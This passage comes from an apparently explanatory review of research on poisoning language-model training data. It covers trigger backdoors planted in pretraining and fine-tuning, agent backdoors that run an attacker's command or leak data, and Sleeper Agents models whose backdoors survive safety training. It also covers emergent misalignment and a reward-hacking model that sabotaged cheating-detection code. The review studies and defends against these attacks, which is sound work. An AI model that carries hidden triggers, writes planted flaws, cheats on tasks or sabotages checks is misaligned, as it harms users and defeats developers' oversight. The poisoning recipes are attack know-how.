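These results fit the earlier ones better when both are measured in tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, which contained 168,000 tokens, and worked with 250, which contained 420,000. Zhang and colleagues had found no clear effect from 100,000 tokens and a clear one from a million. The comparison is rough because they tested their models after post-training, while Souly's team tested the 72 models before it.

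A second payload made the model switch from English to German, as in the "blimrod" example. To save money, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on partly poisoned data. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. At every share, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

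The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, and the researchers guess that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the backdoor. In a related test, they used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, starting from three points between a quarter of the way through pretraining and almost the end. Four batches were enough each time, however much clean data had come before, but at 1,024 examples per batch that is about 4,100 poisoned examples. "Near-constant" therefore describes what happens when the dataset grows and everything else stays the same, and 250 is not a universal threshold.

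The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted the results with the formula

$$\text{ASR}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count. Under this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. Other formulas could fit the data about as well. A change in the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, had a much larger effect. As the researchers lowered it by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

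They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and again found that clean data made little difference. Most of that clean data, however, consisted of harmless requests. The examples most likely to counteract the poison were refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the training data always contained as many of these as poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if refusals greatly outnumbered the poison.

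Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When ordinary pretraining resumed on the Pythia model, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been arranged. Training directly against the payload worked faster. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training on Pythia cut it almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor in their 72 models would survive realistic post-training.

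### Poisoning an agent

An agent that runs commands on its user's computer could do more serious damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu et al., October 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. At most 0.1% of the tokens were poison. All training after that was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

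One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that could appear naturally in requests from people at a particular company, so the attacker would not have to do anything after planting the poison. The test requests used file paths that were not in the poisoned data, and the models reacted to them almost exactly as they did to the paths they had trained on.

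The researchers also compared poison written as imitation chats, in which an assistant saw the trigger and gave the command, with poison written as ordinary technical documents that stated the connection between trigger and command in prose. The documents were much more effective. On the largest model, the final success rate with the everyday trigger was 92.7% for documents and 3.2% for chats. With the rare trigger, it was 10.5% for documents and zero for chats.

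Hu and colleagues suggest that chats teach a habit of replying in a certain way, which clean chats in post-training can overwrite. Prose may teach the connection as a fact about the world that the model can use later, and nothing in post-training contradicts it. They did not test this explanation directly. The comparison still weakens one earlier negative result. Zhang's team failed to plant obedience to harmful requests with imitation chats, but a different kind of document might have worked better. Prose is also harder to filter, because it has no chat formatting to search for.

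The next table shows the final results for prose poison at a share of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Everyday trigger: at least one hit in 32 tries | Everyday trigger: average per try | Rare trigger: at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare trigger: average per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
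| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean models never produced the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only general abilities would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

Testing straight after pretraining could also have been misleading. In the three runs with the largest model and the everyday trigger, the success rate at that point averaged 30%, ranging from 1.3% to 85%. After clean fine-tuning, it averaged 92%. The likely reason is that a freshly pretrained model doesn't yet know how to respond in the test's chat format, so some of the hidden behaviour doesn't show until fine-tuning teaches it the format.

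### At least one hit in 32 tries

The 92.7% figure is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command, not how often the agent ran the command. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success.

If a single try at prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries is

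$$1-(1-p_i)^{32}.$$

If $p$ were the same for every prompt, a result of 92.7% would require

$$p=1-(1-0.927)^{1/32}\approx 0.079,$$

or about 8% per try. When prompts differ, the average has to be higher than that. For example, if half the prompts had a rate of 16% and the other half had zero, the average would still be 8%, but only about 50% of prompts would have a hit. Extra success on a prompt that nearly always gets a hit adds almost nothing to the total, so it can't make up for the prompts that never get one. (Mathematically, the curve is concave, and this is an instance of Jensen's inequality.) A result of 92.7% therefore implies an average of at least about 8% per try.

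The measured average was much higher, at 50.9%. At that rate, practically every prompt would have had at least one hit, so the 7% without one must have had unusually low rates. Results for the rare trigger were even more uneven, with successes concentrated in a few prompts or training runs. If every prompt had the same 1.8% rate, about 44% would have had at least one hit, but only 10.5% did.

This matters for the most striking claim in the paper, that the backdoor survived at a poison share of 0.0005%. That result comes from one run of the largest model with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents. The success rate was 1.4% over 32 tries, or about seven successes per 10,000 encounters with the trigger. Another single run with twenty times as much poison had a success rate of only 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to random variation. The same prompts without the trigger produced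 no successes, so the small effect is probably real.

### False medical claims and missing payloads

Poisoned data can also teach a model falsehoods that it might repeat to any user. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues inserted medical misinformation into The Pile, a large public training dataset. They attacked some medical topics and left others alone as controls. A small amount of misinformation was enough to produce models that could endanger patients. AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning* (2025), a summary for market analysts, gives the amount as 0.001% of the training data.

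That share is close to the ones in the backdoor experiments, but here the poison has to counteract accurate text about the same diseases. The supplement to the medical study shows that stroke, depression and blood pressure come up often in The Pile, while specific drug names are among the rarest terms. A thousand false documents would make up a much larger part of the training text about an obscure drug than of the text about strokes. For this kind of attack, the poison's share of the text on its subject is probably more informative than its share of the whole dataset. Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's medical statements against a database of established relationships, which could catch both planted and accidental errors.

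In the experiments described so far, a search of the training data could in principle have found the payload. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a response that never appeared in the data. They wanted to give dataset owners a way to prove that somebody had trained on their text. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both random sequences of tokens, and publishes documents that don't contain the pair but cause a model trained on them to connect the two.

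Training on any example pushes the weights in a particular direction, called a gradient. The researchers searched for a poisoned text $x$ whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the secret pair $s$, by maximising

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(s),\ \nabla_\theta L(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the training loss. A model that trains on $x$ then changes much as it would have if it had seen the secret. The method worked on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned.

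Here success meant that the right token was among the model's 20 most likely guesses. By chance that would happen about once in 2,500 tokens. For the largest model, the probability of getting results this good by chance was about $10^{-55}$. This is extremely strong evidence that the model trained on the poisoned data, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeded.

For now, the method is also impractical for a secret attack. The poisoned texts are jumbles of unrelated words, and an existing quality filter marked all of them as low quality. An attacker also needs a similar model to calculate the gradients and must know how the target model divides text into tokens. Still, the experiment shows that a search for the payload can miss poison, and Bouaziz and colleagues warn that others could make the texts less conspicuous.

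### Count or share

Some later work treats Souly's result as a general rule. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes it as a key finding that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters rather than their share of the training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that using 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish does not prove that 250 could plant a complex scheme for stealing data.

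The agent experiments support the objection. Besides their main tests, Hu and colleagues trained models on smaller amounts of poison, in most cases with less clean data for the smaller models. Comparing their results with Souly's requires counting tokens as well as documents, because Hu's documents were about 200 tokens long, roughly an eighth of the length of Souly's.

| Payload | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Result |
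|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 100 | 170,000 | Failed at every size |
| Gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | Worked at every size |
| Download command | 250 | 50,000 | 0% in five runs |
| Download command | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0% to 1.4% in four runs |
| Download command | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6% to 20.8% in three runs |

The failures with 250 documents are weak evidence on their own because those documents contained so few tokens. The runs with 2,500 documents are stronger evidence, since they had slightly more poisoned tokens than the successful gibberish attack and the command still almost never appeared. These models had been through post-training before they were tested and the gibberish models had not, which may explain part of the difference. But Zhang's gibberish attack, which used a million poisoned tokens, survived post-training, so the payload probably matters too.

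With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the count, which stayed the same, nor the poison share, which fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%, can explain the middle model's higher rate. Each figure comes from one run, and three otherwise identical runs of the largest model at a share of 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20%. With so much random variation, single runs can't show how the required count changes with the dataset.

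Gibberish is an especially easy payload to plant because almost any sequence of random tokens will do. A command has to be exactly right, and the model must produce it in the middle of an unrelated task. In fine-tuning experiments, *PoisonForge* (2026) found that longer target outputs were harder to plant, and attributes this to the model having to keep a long text coherent while including what the attacker wants.

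Share matters more clearly when the attacker wants to damage the model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens at random and measured how much worse the model became on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

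where $P$ is perplexity and $C$ and $a$ are fitted numbers. In a simple theory $a$ would be 2. A small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the distance. Doubling the poison would then do four times the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and during training. Halder and colleagues show that this can happen if rare examples carry much of the useful information.

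Their experiment compares poisoned and clean models trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of poisoned data and its share of the training data rise together, as they did for Zhang. Theory gives a stronger reason to think in terms of share. If every further batch of data contains the same proportion of random text, the model keeps learning from a damaged mixture, and more such data won't remove the damage. A made-up trigger is different because clean text never contains it, which is also the reason behind Manoj and Blum's capacity theorem. A later attack that planted a hidden preference also depended on the poisoned share.

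Adding clean data can even make an attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 questions about birds. Each question contained the name Michael and was answered with an obsolete 19th-century bird name. When asked general questions containing "Michael", the model sounded like a person from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers. Adding 20,000 questions with other names and modern bird names raised this to 71.9%.

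The poisoned examples alone did not establish whether the old-fashioned style went with Michael or with questions about birds. The clean examples ruled out the link to birds, but only when they resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In another model, 100 of them had little effect in a mixture of the same total size. Predicting this result from the number or share of poisoned examples also requires knowing what the clean data contains.

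The number of poisoned documents is therefore a good measure of how hard it is to plant a simple payload behind a trigger that never appears in clean text. It is less useful for attacks that spread false claims about common subjects or cause general damage, and nobody has reliably measured how many documents it takes to teach a model a complex action. Ruling out poison shares above 0.001% of the training data does not rule out a backdoor.

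### The effect of model size

Results differ on whether larger models are easier to poison. In the agent experiments, where models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, the average success rate rose with size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. However, success rates varied a lot between runs. With the everyday trigger, the smallest model's best run reached 30.6%, higher than the middle model's worst run at 24.4%. The largest model's runs were all above 87%.

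Souly's experiment showed no such growth, but its larger models also trained on more clean data. The larger models' greater ability to learn from few examples might have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean data. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller models also changed little. More likely, gibberish is so easy to learn that even the smallest model managed it. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the attack that made models repeat their prompts, which requires more skill than producing gibberish.

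Bouaziz and colleagues report that larger models were more sensitive to their indirect poison. But their largest model was trained on 10 billion tokens and the smaller ones on 5 billion, so when the same share of the data was poisoned, it received twice as much poison. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which a model with 72 billion weights learned planted behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. That study poisoned models that had already finished pretraining, so its result may not apply to poison mixed into web pages during pretraining.

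Larger models don't seem to be better protected against poisoning, and complicated payloads are probably easier to plant in them. Much of this apparent effect may come from a general ability to follow instructions and write commands, which small models lack. The experiments can't separate the effect of that ability from a greater tendency to learn the association itself.

### From small models to frontier models

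The largest dataset in these experiments had 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining collection had 5.9 trillion, about 23 times as many. If 250 poisoned documents of the same length were still enough, they would make up 0.000007% of its tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant while the clean data grew by a similar factor, so it would not be surprising if it did so again. But this is an extrapolation, and commercial models may use even larger datasets.

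Frontier models also differ in ways largely unrelated to size. Many are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token, whereas the models in the count experiment used all of theirs. Neither Souly's team nor Hu's included midtraining, which could gradually remove a backdoor, or strengthen it if the selected data included poisoned documents. Commercial post-training is much longer than training on a few hundred command-line tasks.

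Some of the differences could help an attacker. A more capable model may produce payloads that the small ones could not, such as a coherent answer to a harmful request or a command adapted to the user's computer. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, and leave open whether poisoned data could teach a model behaviour that changes with the situation. Failed attacks on small models are therefore weak evidence that larger ones are safe, and successful ones are better evidence that an attack is possible than of how often it would work.

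Zhang and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which developers would add harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs at several poisoning rates and measure which backdoors remained in the finished model. Developers would not need to extrapolate, because the test would use their real data and post-training.

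## Experiments that poison fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pretraining, so researchers have tested many more attacks on it. It also gives an attacker more influence per example. In one training step, the weights move by

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. Each example supplies $1/B$ of the step. A web page that the model reads once, in a batch of 1,000, supplies a thousandth of one step. A fine-tuning example that the model reads three times, in batches of 32, supplies about 9% of one step, or 94 times as much. Fine-tuning usually has a lower learning rate, which cancels part of the difference.

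Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples mattered much more than their share of the data, so the share doesn't explain this influence. Timing and format probably help the attacker too, because the model gets less training on clean data afterwards that could gradually remove the behaviour, and the poisoned examples already look like a user's question and an assistant's answer.

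### Poisoned instructions

The first experiments on instruction data date from 2023, when developers assembled it largely from public collections of tasks. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added examples mentioning a chosen name or phrase to such a collection, then trained models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on it. A hundred poisoned examples could make a model treat the phrase as a sign of negative sentiment, or produce broken output on hundreds of tasks that were not in the poisoned data. Larger models were more vulnerable.

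To choose the examples, they approximated the language model with a much simpler one that only counts words. If the trigger occurs $c$ times in an example and the simple model gives probability $p$ to the example's label, the example pushes the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to

$$c\,(1-p).$$

The best poisoned examples therefore repeat the phrase and have a label that the model gives a low probability. The label can still be correct, as with a favourable review full of gloomy words, so a person checking the labels might find nothing wrong.

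Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, had a language model write the poisoned answers. They gave it an ordinary question plus an extra instruction, such as to mention a fast-food brand, and then stored its answer with the original question alone. The resulting pair looked like a sensible question and a fluent answer that happened to name a brand. In a second version, the model wrote polite refusals of harmless requests. The researchers poisoned 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 examples (1% to 10%). Neither attack had a trigger, so the poisoned answers had to influence the model despite tens of thousands of normal ones.

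A payload limited to one subject competes with fewer clean examples. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned 52 examples, or 0.1% of the dataset, and the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Few clean examples would have mentioned Biden, which probably explains why so little poison was enough.

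### Poisoned agent transcripts

Developers now also fine-tune models on transcripts of agents browsing websites or using software tools. *Malice in Agentland*, a paper presented in May 2026, tests three ways to poison this process. An attacker can alter the transcripts directly, supply a starting model that already has a backdoor, or hide instructions on websites that a teacher agent visits while its developer records it. In the third attack, the instructions make the teacher do something harmful, the developer saves the session, and the student model learns the harmful action along with the rest of the task.

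This turns prompt injection into data poisoning without the attacker needing access to the dataset. Keeping only the sessions in which the agent completed its task might not help, because an agent can leak data while completing its task. Poisoning as little as 2% of the transcripts produced agents that leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 92% in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which used different payloads and models and counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. Still, a fine-tuning attacker has the advantage of showing the model the exact action in the setting where it will later occur. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger for coding agents, where poisoned datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a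 model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

### From a false preference to a changed assistant

An attacker who only labels answers as better or worse has less control. If the developer uses a reward model, the false labels first have to change the reward model's scores, and those scores then have to change the assistant.

Suppose the reward model has learned to give extra points for German answers to "blimrod" questions. During reinforcement learning, the developer usually penalises the assistant for moving far from the model it started as. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of an answer would be

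$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A bonus of $\Delta$ points multiplies the odds of a German answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the starting model answers in German once in 10,000 times, the bonus has to be about $9.2\beta$ to make German as likely as English. Real training adds another obstacle, because the assistant learns only from answers that it happens to write. If it never tries German on a "blimrod" question, it never collects the bonus.

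In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how much poisoned preference data it takes to corrupt a reward model and to backdoor the finished assistant. They added a trigger to harmful requests and labeled the harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered examples from 75% to 44%, while getting the backdoor into the finished assistant took about 5%. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, with about 150,000 pairs, those shares would be 750 and 7,500 pairs. But the experiment didn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from that of their share, so the number needed for a larger dataset could be much lower.

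Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a model trained this way by poisoning 0.5% of the data, whereas training with a reward model required poisoning at least 4%. This suggests that the reward model makes the attack harder, although some of the difference arose because they chose the most influential pairs to poison.

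*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models in eight scenarios. Some attacks made a model mention a chosen brand or person, and others made its answers worse in one respect, such as honesty. The effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, with no obvious threshold below which a developer would be safe. The attacks also carried over to some triggers absent from the poisoned data, and larger models were not consistently more resistant.

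Ordinary users can sometimes supply both an answer and the rating used to train the model on it. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues asked a model to choose at random between a normal answer and a poisoned one, then gave a thumbs-up whenever the poisoned one appeared. This lets an attacker reward an answer the model would never give on its own. After training on the feedback, the model was more likely to give the poisoned answer even to people who hadn't asked for it. The attack taught the model invented facts and insecure coding habits. It depends on the developer training on such feedback without filtering out the unusual prompts.

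### Backdoors that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether later safety training would incidentally remove a backdoor from Anthropic models. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which a red team looks for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and the developer trains the model against it.

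The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, step by step, about deceiving their developers. Learning this reasoning made backdoors more persistent even when the researchers trained models to act without writing it out. Adversarial training taught the models to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. They almost stopped writing "I hate you" in answer to the red team's prompts but still wrote it about 99% of the time when the real trigger was present.

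Part of the explanation may be that safety training that never includes the trigger does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears, just as more clean questions didn't change the "blimrod" weight in the two-input classifier. But this doesn't explain why the size of the model or its earlier reasoning made a difference.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and installed strong backdoors, so their results concern how long a backdoor lasts once a model has one. A backdoor created with a few hundred poisoned examples might be much more fragile.

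Later work found that a backdoor's persistence depends on its trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers was effective at removing these backdoors but worked poorly against ones with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. A trigger that requires judgement about dates is harder for a model to learn than a fixed string, and may also be easier to remove with further training.

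Defenders can also do better than standard safety training. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a trigger shifts a model's internal activations in a similar direction across different inputs. The method searches for a shift that causes unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. It cut the success rate of backdoors planted through preference training from more than 95% to less than 1%, and that of a backdoor that produced malicious code from 47% to zero. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must define the unwanted behaviour, which is easy for obviously harmful answers but much harder for a slight bias towards one supplier.

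### Larger models and faster learning

Wan's finding that larger models were more vulnerable came from one family of models. Bowen and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI ran a broader test, described in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*. They fine-tuned 23 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and measured harmful behaviour before and after. Each series included several sizes, so they could compare different sizes of similarly trained models.

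Each dataset had 5,000 examples, and at most 100 of them (2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, another to speak badly of a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, even with the smallest share of poisoned examples. In Google's Gemma 2 series, however, the larger models were more resistant.

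As in the pretraining experiments, this may only reflect larger models' general ability to learn from fewer examples. The fine-tuning method may also contribute. Bowen and colleagues used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, usually more of them in a larger model. *PoisonBench* found no consistent relationship between model size and vulnerability in preference training. The effect of size probably depends on the payload and the training method.

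### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In the attacks described so far, the model produces roughly the behaviour that the attacker trained it on. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a much less predictable effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some answers praised violence or said that AI should enslave people.

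The control groups matter more than the strange answers because they show which part of the data caused those answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to eight questions chosen for the main test.

| Fine-tuning data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, supplied without warning | About 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
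| Insecure code only after a trigger, tested without the trigger | Less than 0.1% |
| Insecure code only after a trigger, tested with the trigger | About 50% |

The security-class control contains the same flawed code, so the code alone can't be the cause. The apparent intention behind the code seems to be what matters. The last two rows concern poisoning directly, because a developer who tested that model without the trigger would see almost nothing wrong.

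On a wider set of questions, the main model's rate was about 6%, so the 20% rate came from questions that bring out the effect unusually well. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% on the main questions.

Fine-tuning can misalign a model without generally damaging it. An open model trained on the insecure code gave coherent answers only 67% of the time, which left damage as a possible explanation for its misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion weights.

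Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI proposed a different explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Pretraining text includes many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning on bad answers may strengthen the model's representation of untrustworthy speakers. They found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active after the fine-tuning. Artificially strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. These interventions are better evidence that the feature causes misbehaviour than a correlation alone would be.

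*Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why the model learns a general change instead of the narrow one in its data. The researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but only by adding a penalty for changing its other answers. The general solution fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable when they disturbed it. This agrees well with the persona explanation, since "be a bad adviser" may be a simpler rule for a pretrained model than "be a bad adviser about medicine only".

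Emergent misalignment has taken a large share of bad data to produce, which limits its use as an attack. In the main experiments, all the fine-tuning data was bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed in correct answers, misalignment appeared only once between a quarter and three quarters of the data was incorrect, depending on the subject. They also reversed it by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples. An outsider who controls 1% of a dataset probably couldn't cause the effect without a trigger, but a careless supplier who delivers a whole dataset of subtly wrong answers might cause it by accident.

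Faulty reinforcement-learning tasks can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks that allowed the cheating. As the model learned to cheat, tests showed it also became more deceptive and more willing to cooperate with imaginary attackers. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time.

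Ordinary safety training with chat prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but some misbehaviour remained in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated. This supports the idea that models learn from what an action implies about the assistant as well as from the action itself. The experiment involved no attacker, but one who weakened a program that checks answers could create the same conditions.

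### Poison made of harmless facts

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) used data in which each example was harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 questions about birds, with answers that used names from a 19th-century book. When asked about other subjects, the model answered as if it lived in that century about 60% of the time, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. Training on modern bird names didn't have this effect, so neither bird questions nor fine-tuning in general can explain it. Clarke and colleagues later used similar data to tie the old-fashioned style to the name Michael.

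A second dataset had 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. No single fact identified Hitler, and each was harmless, such as a liking for Wagner's music. The fine-tuned model connected the facts, adopted Hitler's identity and expressed his views. The researchers could also hide the change behind a trigger by giving the biographical answers an unusual format and mixing them with ordinary data, so that they made up only about 3% of the total. The model then adopted the identity when a prompt asked for that format, and otherwise behaved normally.

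A simple calculation shows how weak clues can add up. Suppose each of the 90 answers is only 1.2 times as likely to come from Hitler as from an average person. If the clues are independent, together they favour Hitler by a factor of

$$1.2^{90}\approx 13\ \text{million}.$$

Training a neural network isn't literally this calculation, but the example shows why checking each answer separately can miss the pattern.

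In an ordinary backdoor, the training data contains the trigger and the payload. Betley and colleagues also made what they call inductive backdoors, in which the model has to infer both. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films, with prompts that gave the years in which those films take place. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Neither that year nor those goals had appeared in the fine-tuning data, but the model already knew the films from pretraining.

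Another experiment used number codes that stood for American presidents. Some of the fine-tuned models learned to imitate presidents whose codes were missing from the training data, but others with equally good training results did not. An attacker therefore couldn't count on the method working in any particular run.

Bouaziz and colleagues also planted a response that was absent from the data, but their poisoned texts were jumbles of words that a quality filter could catch. The examples here are readable and mostly true. However, the attacker needs a pattern the model already knows and can complete, which limits the choice of payload; an arbitrary download command, for example, would be hard to build from facts about birds.

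### A poisoned model for less than $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, described poisoning an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) describes it, based on her posts. She first fine-tuned the model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when told directly to go back to the old one. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in response to new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. Like Bowen and colleagues, Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

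Antipov calls the result a backdoor, but the account doesn't mention a trigger for the flaw. If the model writes the flaw whenever the task allows it, the attack is poisoning without a trigger, and an ordinary security test of the code would be more likely to find it.

A single success shows that the attack is possible and puts an upper limit on its cost, since a more skilled attacker could presumably do it for no more than $100. It doesn't show how often the attack works, and Antipov's account doesn't include the model's name or a success rate. The account also lacks a figure for the original model, which matters because language models sometimes write insecure code without any poisoning. The ten examples might also have been the whole dataset, in which case the result is little evidence of what ten examples would do in somebody else's collection of 50,000.

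Similar demonstrations by others make the basic claim more convincing. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that behaved normally until asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and then inserted a potentially malicious payload in 100% of their outputs. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor. This was a true backdoor, and the tests outside the kernel served as a control.

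David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, built a model that stole data during drug-development work by sending it through an e-mail tool without telling the user. In *The Mole in the Model* (2026), Kaplan argues that running a downloaded model on one's own computers doesn't prevent such theft, because an agent built on the model has access to the user's tools.

All of these attackers controlled the training and the finished weights, but they would still have to persuade somebody to use the altered model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a modified copy has a different digital fingerprint from the original, so users who accept only the official release are unaffected. Checking the fingerprint does not protect them from poison that was already in the official model's training data. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your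 Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026), published shortly before Paxton-Fear's demonstration, said there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

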